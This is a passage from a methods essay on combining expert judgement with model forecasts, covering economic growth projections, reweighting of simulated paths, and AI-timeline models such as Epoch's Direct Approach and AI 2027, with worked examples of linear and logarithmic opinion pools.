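|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.673 | 0.475 | 30% |
| 6 | 0.327 | 1.131 | 0.370 | 23% |
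| 2 | 0.399 | 0.829 | 0.331 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.215 | 1.094 | 0.235 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.659 | 0.130 | 8% |
| 7 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.045 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.087 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.894 | – | 0 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.727 | – | 0 |

Economists 4 and 5 were about equally accurate, but economist 5 gave narrower ranges and so earned nearly twice the weight. Narrow ranges cannot make up for poor accuracy, because the weight multiplies accuracy by informativeness, and in this panel accuracy varies by a factor of more than 2,000 while informativeness varies only by a factor of four. The tenth economist declined to answer the test questions, so could be included only in a version that weighted everyone equally.

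The performance-weighted forecast draws on at most six people, three of whom have almost three-quarters of the weight. A stricter version of Cooke's method, which picks the accuracy threshold that gives the best combined score, would have put all the weight on economist 1. The researchers preferred the 0.05 threshold because the resulting forecast changed little when they removed any one person.

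This was a good panel by the standards of such exercises. Six of the nine scored economists passed the 0.05 threshold, whereas a review of 49 earlier studies found that three-quarters of 530 experts would have failed it. The performance-weighted combination was also more informative than the equally weighted one on the test questions (0.457 against 0.266), with no meaningful difference in accuracy. But all 11 questions concern the recent past. Someone who knows how fast China grew after 1980, and how uncertain to be about it, does not necessarily have any special insight into the twenty-third century. Cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights on some test questions and check them on others, cannot show whether good performance carries over to such distant forecasts, because it uses only questions with known answers. A panel on AI timelines would face the same problem. Its members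 could show that they are well calibrated about last year's benchmark scores, but not about when a kind of AI that has never existed will arrive.

### Fitting the paths to the survey

The National Academies committee had advised giving experts more influence at longer horizons, where historical data are a weaker guide. Rennert and colleagues raised the experts' share linearly from 0% in 2030 to 100% in 2200, so it is about 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100. For each date, they averaged the model's and the experts' cumulative distributions in these proportions and took target quantiles from the result. They then used iterative proportional fitting to reweight the 2,000 paths to match these quantiles for every year.

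At all four dates, the experts' combined distribution had a lower median and a narrower range than the model's, so reweighting the paths lowered the growth forecast and reduced its uncertainty. Most of the economists expected slower growth than over the past hundred years. Their combined 1% and 99% quantiles for average annual growth up to 2300 were −0.6% and +4.4%. Compounded over 280 years, these rates still imply a very wide range of income per person, from less than a fifth of its 2020 level to about 170,000 times that level.

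The same project handled population differently. Nine demographers reviewed preliminary population projections and agreed that the range for fertility in 2300 was too narrow. The lower end of the 95% interval for the world average was 1.66 children per woman, and they suggested lowering it to 1.2. The researchers added a worldwide random component to the fertility model and ran it again, rather than reweighting the existing simulations. Reweighting works better for a model whose range is too wide, like the growth model, than for one whose range is too narrow, and AI timeline models could err in either direction.

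### The treatment of extreme futures

Some of the original growth paths were so extreme that Rennert and colleagues changed them before reweighting. Growth of 5% a year until 2300 would multiply income per person more than 800,000 times, to over $10 billion, and a decline of 1% a year would cut income by more than 90%. No country has sustained either rate for nearly that long. Rennert and colleagues attributed such paths to the model's distributional assumptions, not to the data behind it, and consulted Stock, who helped develop the model, about how to limit them.

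To set the limits, the researchers looked up the fastest sustained growth and decline that any country had recorded, for horizons of up to 150 years. Over fifty years, for example, these were +7.0% a year in Equatorial Guinea and −2.4% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They also took the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles of the economists' combined forecast for growth to 2300, which were −0.88% and +5.1% a year. At each horizon they applied whichever limit was looser and, according to the online appendix, moved any value beyond the limit back to it. This changed less than 1% of the values in each tail.

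The survey therefore helped determine which futures were possible and then determined how likely they were. The effect was probably small for the social cost of carbon, but in an AI forecast it could remove the outcomes in dispute. Some researchers think that advanced AI could make the economy grow several times faster than any country has grown before. If income per person grew by 15% a year for 25 years and then stayed flat, it would end up 33 times as high, which exceeds the historical limit for fifty years. A forecaster who applied this limit would rule out such a future because it has no precedent, even though the question is whether AI will cause unprecedented growth.

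Limits taken from a survey raise a similar difficulty for arrival dates. Suppose a model puts the automated coder in 2027 in 10 of 1,000 draws, while the panel's 0.5% quantile is the start of 2028. Moving those 10 draws to 2028 makes the probability of arrival in 2027 exactly zero, although the panel gave it 0.5%. Reweighting without limits would have cut the probability from 1% to 0.5% and kept the 10 draws for studying a very early arrival. Limits have some justification, because a badly chosen equation can make a timeline model produce absurd futures, but it is better to correct the equation or to report the results with and without the extreme draws.

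Rennert and colleagues also left out all the forecasts of one expert, whose quantiles allowed for events that would end global civilisation. They judged such events to be outside the scope of the survey and incompatible with the assumptions of US federal policy analysis, and found that this expert's quantiles pulled the combined distribution towards extreme values. The published growth forecast is therefore conditional on civilisation surviving.

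That condition may suit a calculation of what a ton of carbon dioxide costs. In a forecast about AI it would matter much more, because the possibility of catastrophe is one of the main reasons for wanting the forecast. Suppose nine experts give a 1% chance that AI development ends in global collapse and a tenth gives 20%. Their average is 2.9%, and without the tenth expert it is 1%. Cooke's method would at least have excluded people for poor performance on questions with known answers, whereas here the content of the forecast was the reason. A panel could avoid the problem by asking everyone two questions: how likely a catastrophe is, and what they expect if there isn't one. (What such exclusions do to the disagreement that readers can see is a separate issue.)

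### What happens to accuracy

Central-bank researchers can test the same technique on forecasts that come due within months, whereas it will take generations to learn whether the economists improved the growth projections. Clark and Mertens generated 250,000 draws from a statistical model of the US economy each quarter from 1996 to 2025, using only the data available at the time. They then reweighted the draws to fit the probabilities in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and compared the original and reweighted forecasts with what happened.

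The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of the reweighted point forecasts divided by that of the original model. A ratio below 1 means that reweighting reduced the error.

| Quarters ahead | GDP growth | Unemployment | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

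The largest gains were for the current quarter, where forecasters can draw on news that is not yet in the official statistics. Reweighting cut the error in year-ahead unemployment forecasts by about a fifth, though the unemployment gains were not statistically significant. Beyond a year, it barely improved forecasts of GDP growth.

The interest-rate column tests the relationships between variables that a reweighted forecast inherits from its model. The survey does not ask for probabilities about interest rates, so any change in those forecasts came through the model's links between interest rates and the other variables. The errors fell by 8 or 9% at horizons of a year or more, and these gains are significant. The links were therefore good enough for the experts' answers about other variables to improve the interest-rate forecasts. But when Clark and Mertens fitted only the survey's probabilities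 for inflation, the unemployment forecasts did not improve.

That is encouraging for reweighting in general, but less so for AI. The economic model's link between interest rates and unemployment comes from data going back to 1959. Nobody has observed how long superintelligence takes to follow an automated coder, so a timeline model's link between the two is an assumption.

The benefits also came mainly in the years around the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2009, for example, the professional forecasters gave an 89% probability that GDP would fall that year, while the model's forecast was much more optimistic. Reweighting sharply lowered the model's growth forecast and raised its unemployment forecast, although the survey did not yet include probabilities for unemployment. In calmer years the survey added nothing, and between about 2014 and the pandemic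 the original model was often more accurate. From 1996 to 2006 the survey's own probabilities for growth were 20–30% less accurate than the model's, but since then they have been 50–60% more accurate. Part of the difference between periods may be because the survey included probabilities only for GDP growth until 2007.

An earlier study by Clark, Ganics and Mertens (2022), which started from a model built around the survey's point forecasts, also found that fitting the survey's probabilities helped in some periods.

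The professional forecasters did well in 2009 when the recession was already under way and they could see banks failing and firms laying people off. They were also forecasting at most three years ahead. The result supports listening to people who can observe a change before it shows up in a model's data, such as researchers using a new AI system before its benchmark scores are out. It gives much less support to a panel's view of 2050, even though advanced AI would be a much sharper break with the past than a recession and so might seem to make expert judgement especially valuable.

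### How many quantiles to ask for

Clark and Mertens also tested how much of the survey a forecaster needs to use. When they fitted only the medians, the gains shrank, and the errors for near-term growth and for interest rates at most horizons became larger than the original model's. Fitting the 15%, 50% and 85% quantiles recovered most of the benefit of using the full set of probabilities. So reweighting an AI model to match only a headline median date may make its forecasts worse. These results seem to support LEAP's practice of collecting three quantiles, although Clark and Mertens had to estimate each quantile from the midpoint of a range, which may have made the median-only version perform worse than it would have with exact medians.

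Fitting many probabilities at once can produce a distribution with more than one peak. During the recovery from the pandemic, the reweighted distributions for growth and unemployment each had two peaks, because the survey put a lot of probability on particular ranges while the shape within each range still came from the model. Montes-Galdón, Paredes and Wolf (2026), in *A robust approach to tilting*, list multiple peaks among the faults of entropic tilting, along with distributions that collapse onto very few outcomes. They propose choosing the new distribution from a family of smooth curves that can be skewed and have heavy tails. This would give a tidier AI timeline, but it would also lose any genuine second peak, such as one that reflects the chance of AI arriving either within a few years through current methods or decades later through new ones.

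### Scenarios for AI

There appears to be no published case in which anyone has reweighted simulated AI futures to match experts' forecasts. Several studies come close.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In its model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises output and forces some office workers and professionals to look for jobs in other occupations. The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much time it saves, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how hard it is for displaced workers to find other jobs.

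Korinek and colleagues say they attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and they did not fit them to experts' forecasts. They chose the inputs to span the range of published predictions. However, they also asked 10,980 American adults about five of the inputs in August 2026 and ran the model on the answers.

Survey respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, as well as a skilled professional. To turn the answers into a model input, the researchers multiplied the share of tasks that a respondent expected AI to manage by 2030 by 0.95, since some knowledge work will still have to happen in person, and by 0.62, the share of wages that goes to knowledge work. For someone who expected AI to do six of the eight tasks, the result was that AI could do about 44% of the economy's work. The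 other four inputs came from similar conversions. The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Median of public's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
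| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |

The public's answers thus imply an economy close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the implied gain in GDP was between 3% and 19%. This range measures disagreement among respondents and isn't anyone's 50% probability interval, because each respondent gave a single value for each input and no probabilities.

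The result also depends heavily on how the question is worded. The same survey asked people in cognitive occupations how much of their own working time would go on tasks that AI could do about as well as they could by 2030. Their median answer was 27%, while their answers to the list of eight tasks implied 71%. Using the lower figure would have brought the public's economy much closer to the modest scenario in this respect. The respondents are also members of the public, most with no special knowledge of AI, so the exercise shows how to run a model on people's beliefs but does not provide an expert forecast.

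### Why three scenarios are too few to reweight

Someone could try to add probabilities to Korinek and colleagues' scenarios by reweighting them to fit a survey of experts, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey collected predictions from 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%.

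Suppose a forecaster starts with equal probabilities for the three scenarios and tilts them until average growth in the year to 2030 is 2.5%. The modest scenario ends up with 96.7%, the substantial one with 3.3%, and the extreme one with less than one in a million. The survey does not support these probabilities, because the calculation treats a median as an average. A person who gave the modest scenario a 95% chance and the extreme one 5% would have a median of 2.4%, but an average of just over 3%. A model with thousands of draws would reduce the problem, since many of them would have growth near 2.5%, but the target would still be wrong.

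More usefully for this purpose, the survey also asked people what they would expect if AI progressed rapidly, surpassing human performance on many cognitive and physical tasks. A modeller could compare these conditional forecasts with the draws in which AI progresses that fast, and fit them separately from the probability of rapid progress. This would keep disagreement about what AI will do to the economy separate from disagreement about when AI will be able to do it.

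When a scenario specifies only a few numbers, such as median growth, Adrian and colleagues tilt a baseline forecast to fit them, which produces a full distribution for that scenario. Their method would turn each of Korinek and colleagues' single paths into a range of possible outcomes, but someone would still have to supply the baseline distribution and the probability of each scenario.

Economic models can also use experts' timelines directly. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) studies how people might save and invest if they expect AI to transform the economy. It takes its yearly probabilities of transformative AI from the forecasting platform Metaculus and from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines. The paper has no separate model-based timeline for these forecasts to correct.

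Reweighting AI timelines in the full sense would need a large set of simulated futures and a panel's quantiles for the same milestone. The AI Futures Model already produces the simulations, and LEAP collects quantiles every few months. But the model simulates the arrival of an automated coder, while LEAP's panelists forecast when a much broader kind of AI will arrive. Adding one question about the automated coder to LEAP's next survey would be enough to try full reweighting.

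## Putting experts' judgements into the model's inputs

Reweighting uses experts' judgements after the model has run. A forecaster can also consult experts beforehand, asking them to forecast the model's inputs, such as spending on computing power or the pace of improvement in algorithms. The model then calculates the date from their answers.

The argument for asking experts about a model's inputs, rather than about when advanced AI will arrive, is that they can learn from experience with the inputs. Spending on training runs, for example, has a record going back more than a decade, and anyone who misjudges next year's figure will know within a year. Nobody can check a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive until it does. Answers to questions about dates also change with the wording, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed.

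Dates also call for arithmetic that people do badly in their heads. Suppose advanced AI needs effective compute *G* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above today's, and that spending, hardware and algorithms add *s*, *h* and *a* orders of magnitude a year. The wait is

*G* / (*s* + *h* + *a*).

With invented values of 7 for *G*, 0.3 each for *s* and *a*, and 0.1 for *h*, the wait is 10 years. Cutting either spending growth or algorithmic progress to 0.1 makes it 14 years. Cutting both makes it more than 23, an increase of about 13 years that few people would guess from two changes that each add four.

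### The test with tournament forecasts

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes the main test of this idea. The forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast global risks and argued about them in teams. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October.

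Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, released in May 2023, estimates when developers will have enough computing power for transformative AI, meaning AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It infers this requirement from scaling laws, which relate an AI model's errors to the computing power used in its training. It then projects spending, hardware and algorithmic progress until they meet the requirement.

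Two tournament questions roughly matched the model's inputs. The first was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The second was how much training efficiency on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, would have improved over AlexNet, an early image classifier, by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar and the institute converted the answers into yearly growth rates and ran Epoch's model on them.

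| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| **Result:** median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
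| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals and the tournament's are 90% intervals. Epoch's cost figure is for 2023, and the others are for 2024. The results are averages of five runs because the numbers varied slightly between runs. The superforecasters' median is especially unsteady because their curve rises by only 15 percentage points between 2050 and 2070, so a shift of five points would move the median by about seven years.

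Spending growth made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch's range implies that spending on the largest training run will grow between 19-fold and 660-fold over ten years, while the superforecasters' range implies that it will less than triple. The starting cost hardly mattered, since at Epoch's growth rates $35 million becomes $60 million within one or two years.

Epoch's inputs extend past trends and do not represent its staff's views, so the test compared continuing trends with slowing ones. The tournament teams had reasons to expect a slowdown. Some thought training costs had stayed at about $10 million for years. Others expected a shortage of text to keep models small, or thought the recent spending had been meant to impress.

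Some of the difference between the experts' and Epoch's estimates of algorithmic progress came from the choice of question, so wording can affect forecasts of inputs as well as dates. Participants saw the ImageNet record, which showed a 44-fold improvement in seven years, or 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. A participant who expected that trend to continue would have given an estimate at the top of the experts' range and near the bottom of Epoch's, which drew on a newer analysis.

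The tournament also had no question about how much computing power transformative AI requires, so Epoch's estimate stayed in all three columns. The modellers therefore still decided a large part of the answer, even with experts' judgements in the inputs. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model instead estimates the requirement from comparisons with the human brain. Hadshar reports that, with superforecasters' inputs from the same tournament, it gives about a 20% chance that the necessary computing power will be attainable by 2050 and 35% by 2070, compared with 38% and 53% for the Direct Approach.

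### Were the inputs any better than dates?

If people judge inputs well, the tournament's forecasts of AI progress should have been accurate. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was probably too low when they gave it, since Epoch estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022.

Forecasters' wider record is no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. Across all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from weapons to renewable energy, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The group's median answer was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the formula either.

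There is some evidence that forecasters learn from feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Forecasters can get this kind of feedback on inputs but not on the arrival of advanced AI, so the argument for asking about inputs still holds, though it is weaker. Where an input has a long and steady record, extrapolating from it may work better than asking experts. Experts are more useful for judging when a trend will bend, though they have had the least practice at this.

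### What participants said when asked directly

Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked the tournament's participants for the probability of transformative AI by 2070. Superforecasters gave 3.8% and experts 16%. Epoch's model had produced 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts' inputs.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2070, from the model with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
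| Transformative AI by 2070, asked directly | 3.8% | 16% |
| AGI by 2070, asked directly | 13% | 25% |
| Median date of transformative AI, from the model with their inputs | 2065 | 2052 |
| Median date of "advanced AI", asked directly | 2060 | 2046 |

The definitions account for part of the gap. In the survey, AI counted as transformative only if world output in some year exceeded that of the highest earlier year by more than 15%. AI could match people at important work and be affordable to train without the world economy growing nearly that fast. In the tournament itself, participants forecast when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. Their dates for that milestone were within six years of the model's.

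But AGI in the survey meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. This definition is much closer to Epoch's, and the answers were still 40 points below the model's, so something besides the growth threshold must explain the difference.

Differences in who was sampled probably don't explain the gap between the survey's 16% and the model's 65%. When Hadshar used only the inputs of people who also answered the survey, the model still gave about 54% and 64%. But this check did not limit the survey answers to people who had forecast the inputs. At most 19 experts had forecast the inputs, while 58 answered the survey question, so most of the people behind the 16% did not contribute to the 65%.

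Participants may have expected obstacles that the model leaves out, such as robotics, regulation or a missing scientific idea, to hold AI back even if computing power is sufficient by 2070. If the 53% chance of sufficient computing power is right, a superforecaster who gives 15% growth a 3.8% chance must think there is only a 7% chance that enough computing power would lead to that growth in time. For the experts, the figure is 25%. If we use the AGI question instead of the growth question, the figures rise to 25% for superforecasters and 38% for experts, which are pessimistic but not bizarre.

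Or they may have distrusted the model itself, especially its estimate of the computing requirement. Hadshar thinks they would very likely have rejected the model's assumptions. We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the cause was distrust or omitted obstacles. Fixing an omission would mean adding a term to the model, while resolving a dispute over the computing requirement would mean asking the experts another question.

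Another possibility is that the participants' beliefs were inconsistent. The experts' median probability of growth above 15% was 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, this could happen only if some individuals contradicted themselves. Superforecasters showed a smaller inconsistency, giving 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Experts' answers about AGI also differed depending on how the question was asked. About 61% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 36% gave it a probability of 50% or more by 2070. The institute did not reward accuracy in this survey, and participants did not discuss their answers as they had in the tournament.

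So the stated 3.8% and the model's 53% are poor standards for judging each other. The natural next step would have been to show participants the dates their inputs implied and ask what they wanted to change.

### When the modellers are the experts

The gap is much smaller among people who accept a model's structure. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, described the model behind *AI 2027* and had professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supply inputs alongside their own. The milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In one version of the model, each forecaster estimated how many months of progress it would take to close a series of capability gaps. For the gap to AI that can work without supplied tests and detailed instructions, for instance, Jurkovic estimated 3 months,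 Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18.

| | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median from the model | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered median | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |

Their final forecasts were one or two years later than the model's, compared with differences of around 50 percentage points in the tournament. Agreement was easier for these forecasters because they were judging a single milestone and could adjust their inputs and final forecasts until the two roughly matched. The tournament's participants couldn't make such adjustments because Epoch's model did not exist yet.

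Each author of the AI Futures Model, which replaced this one, sets their own inputs, so they can trace where they disagree. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median inputs put the arrival of the automated coder in June 2028. Lifland used a slightly longer doubling time for time horizons, which moved the date to October 2028. Lifland then raised the time horizon an automated coder needs from Kokotajlo's estimate of one year to 125 years, which moved the date to December 2029, almost exactly what Lifland's own inputs gave. Most of their disagreement about the date therefore came from their estimates of the required time horizon. Nobody can observe that number either, and experts have no more experience judging it than judging the date.

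### Does such a model only formalise its authors' beliefs?

In mid-2025 a computational physicist, writing under a pseudonym, published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. The physicist's main complaint was that the calculations looked like evidence, but the forecasters' intuitions mostly determined the results.

One target was the assumption, to which Lifland and Jurkovic gave probabilities of 45% and 40%, that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many take

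4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ⋯) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches any time horizon within 45 months, even if it starts from a few nanoseconds. The critic fitted a different type of curve to the same eleven data points. It gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030, when the first type had already gone to infinity. Both matched the data about equally well, so choosing between them required someone's judgement.

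Another target of criticism was the use of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. The authors fitted a curve to past scores and found that AI would match the best humans in 2026. But the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The critic warned that a complicated model makes it easy to build in the answer one wants without readers noticing. Another reader went further and suggested that the authors might as well have drawn the graph by hand.

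Lifland replied on behalf of Kokotajlo as well. They accepted several corrections and paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes, but they defended the use of judgement. They argued that there is too little data to settle every important input, and that leaving out the inputs that lack data would be a worse guess than estimating them. Publishing the inputs had also let the critic find the mistakes. In the discussion that followed, Lifland admitted to probably having tuned the inputs somewhat to fit existing beliefs, and agreed that having so many free inputs was a reason for distrust. A disclaimer added in December of that year states that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

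Lifland's best point was that modelling had changed the authors' minds. Kokotajlo had moved to a later date largely because of it, which could not have happened if the model only restated what Kokotajlo already thought. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 rebuild of the model supports this. The model's median date for full coding automation shifted later by three to five years, and improvements to the modelling accounted for more of the change in the authors' views than new data did. The equations evidently have consequences that their authors do not foresee. That answers the charge that the model only restates its authors' beliefs, but it also means that choices about equations, which the data don't settle either, can move a forecast by years.

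METR built a much simpler version of the AI Futures Model and found that the original's conclusions were fairly robust. This makes it less likely that the original's extra complexity obscures tuning toward a particular answer. METR still had to estimate how effective compute translates into the automation of real tasks, which it names as one of the two main uncertainties.

The AI Futures Project has since tried to guard against tuning. It says it did its best not to look at the results while choosing inputs for the August 2026 update, although Lifland saw the output of a simplified version before setting some of them. It acknowledges that subconscious bias may still have affected its choices. Collecting inputs from people who cannot see the output, as the tournament did by accident, would be a firmer safeguard.

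### Counting the same opinion twice

If a model's inputs are expert judgements, combining its forecast with the experts' forecast counts some of those judgements twice. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on advanced AI by 2035. A panel gives it an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, and so does a model. If the two forecasts rest on separate evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. But if the modellers took their inputs from the panel, most of the agreement comes from those shared inputs, and the probability should stay close to 80%.

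Averaging the two forecasts would avoid the jump to 94% but still give the panel more influence than the forecaster intended. If the panel's opinions account for 60% of the model's result, an equal average gives them 80% of the weight.

This overlap already exists in AI forecasts. To estimate how fast AI's help to programmers is growing, Kokotajlo used surveys in which Anthropic's staff judged how much AI sped up their own work. The average rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, which implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually capable model. Kokotajlo and colleagues also note that some AI company researchers expect automated research soon, and count this as weak evidence for early dates. Company opinions therefore enter the forecast twice, through an input and through stated timelines, and anyone who combined the forecast with LEAP, which also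 has industry members, might count them a third time. If company staff overestimate how much AI helps them, the same error would recur each time and look like independent confirmation.

Forecasters also use one another's judgements. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months instead of 3.5, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. In the three-input model described at the beginning, this moves the forecast date for the automated coder from November 2027 to May 2028. A forecaster who then averaged Kokotajlo's date with Lifland's would count Lifland's opinion twice, once directly and once through Kokotajlo's date.

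A single concern can be counted twice in the same way. Halstead, the third author, found the August 2026 model too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Halstead then reweighted the simulated futures to match, which roughly doubled the weight of those in which the automated coder arrives after 2035. This is a small working example of reweighting AI timelines to a forecaster's judgement, with the modeller as the only expert. Halstead was cautious partly because problems with AI's alignment and reasoning might hold back automated coding. But, as Halstead noted, such problems have already reduced the measured help to programmers, so the trend used in the model should include them. Any further adjustment for these problems should cover only the extent to which they will get worse than the trend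 implies.

The simplest protection is to record the source of each input and the reason for each later adjustment. A panel can then supply the inputs that the modellers had to guess, and the forecaster can leave the panel's stated dates out of the calculation and use them to check the result. If Epoch's model had used the superforecasters' dates as well as their growth rates, the conflict between 53% and 3.8% would have been much harder to see.

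## Averaging model forecasts and expert forecasts

Averaging leaves the model and its inputs unchanged. The forecaster reports a number between the model's probability that advanced AI will arrive by a given year and the panel's probability for the same year. In the tournament comparison, superforecasters gave transformative AI by 2070 a 3.8% chance, while the model produced 53% from their inputs, so an equally weighted average would be about 28%.

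A forecaster can average model and expert forecasts even if they share no equations, and doesn't have to decide which is right. The average can include a simulation, a survey and one person's guess, as long as they are all estimates of when the same milestone will be reached.

Averaging two differing forecasts also guarantees a lower expected penalty than picking one of them at random, if the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose one forecast is 90% and the other is 30%. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.01 and 0.49, or 0.25 on average, while a forecast of 60% gets 0.16. If it doesn't, their penalties are 0.81 and 0.09, or 0.45 on average, while 60% gets 0.36. The averaged forecast's penalty is 0.09 lower in both cases. This difference equals the variance of the two forecasts, so it grows as they move apart.

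With more forecasts, the average can be more accurate than most of them. Suppose five people expect advanced AI in 2029, 2031, 2036, 2041 and 2048, and it arrives in 2035. Their average, 2037, is two years off, and only one of the five did better. This works because some of the forecasts were too early and others too late, so their errors partly cancelled out. If all five had been too late, the average would have been too late as well.

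### Linear and logarithmic pools

Statisticians call a rule for averaging probability distributions an opinion pool. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂,

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, 90% and 30% give 60%.

The logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1:

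*p*(*x*) = *p*₁(*x*)<sup>*w*₁</sup> × *p*₂(*x*)<sup>*w*₂</sup> / *Z*,

where *Z* is the total before rescaling. For 90% and 30%, the event gets √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.520 and its absence gets √(0.1 × 0.7) = 0.265. Dividing 0.520 by the total, 0.784, gives 66%. For a yes-or-no event this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 9 to 1 and 3 to 7.

The logarithmic pool responds much more than the linear pool to forecasts near 0 or 100%. If the 90% forecast becomes 99.9%, the linear pool rises only to 65%, but the logarithmic pool rises to 95% because that forecast's odds go from 9:1 to 999:1. A single forecast of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, while an equally weighted linear pool of two forecasts is always at least half the higher forecast.

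Merging some date ranges doesn't change the linear pool's probabilities for the others, but it can change the logarithmic pool's. For example, a model might give 50% to arrival by 2030, 30% to 2031–2040, and 20% to later or never, while experts give 20%, 30%, and 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 35% for arrival by 2030 whether or not the two later ranges are merged. The logarithmic pool gives 33.9% with three ranges and 33.3% with two.

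The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the forecaster updates on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a discovery doubles the odds of the event. The forecasts of 90% and 30% become 95% and 46%, and their logarithmic pool is 80%, the same as doubling the odds on the original pool of 66%. The linear pool gives 70% if the forecaster updates each forecast and then averages, but 75% if they average first and then update. The two answers differ because the discovery is also evidence for the 90% forecast over the 30% one, and averaging the updated forecasts with the old weights does not account for that.

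The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling matters most when two forecasters are confident of different dates. Suppose one expects advanced AI around 2030 and the other around 2050, each with a bell-shaped curve and a standard deviation of five years. Both give only a 16% chance that it will arrive between 2035 and 2045. The linear pool keeps both peaks and also gives 16%. The logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on 2040, and gives 68%.

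A combined forecast that peaks between the two originals is reasonable if both are based on the same evidence and differ only through noise in judgement. It is badly wrong if one forecast assumes that current methods will be enough and the other assumes that AI needs a breakthrough that is decades away, because the truth then probably lies near one of the original peaks. The linear pool suits such cases because it keeps both peaks.

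### Epoch AI's review of timelines

Epoch AI used both rules in its *Literature review of TAI timelines*, which collected five forecasts of transformative AI (TAI) from explicit models and five from people's judgement. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and each judgement by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated. The table shows the average weights.

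| Forecast | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
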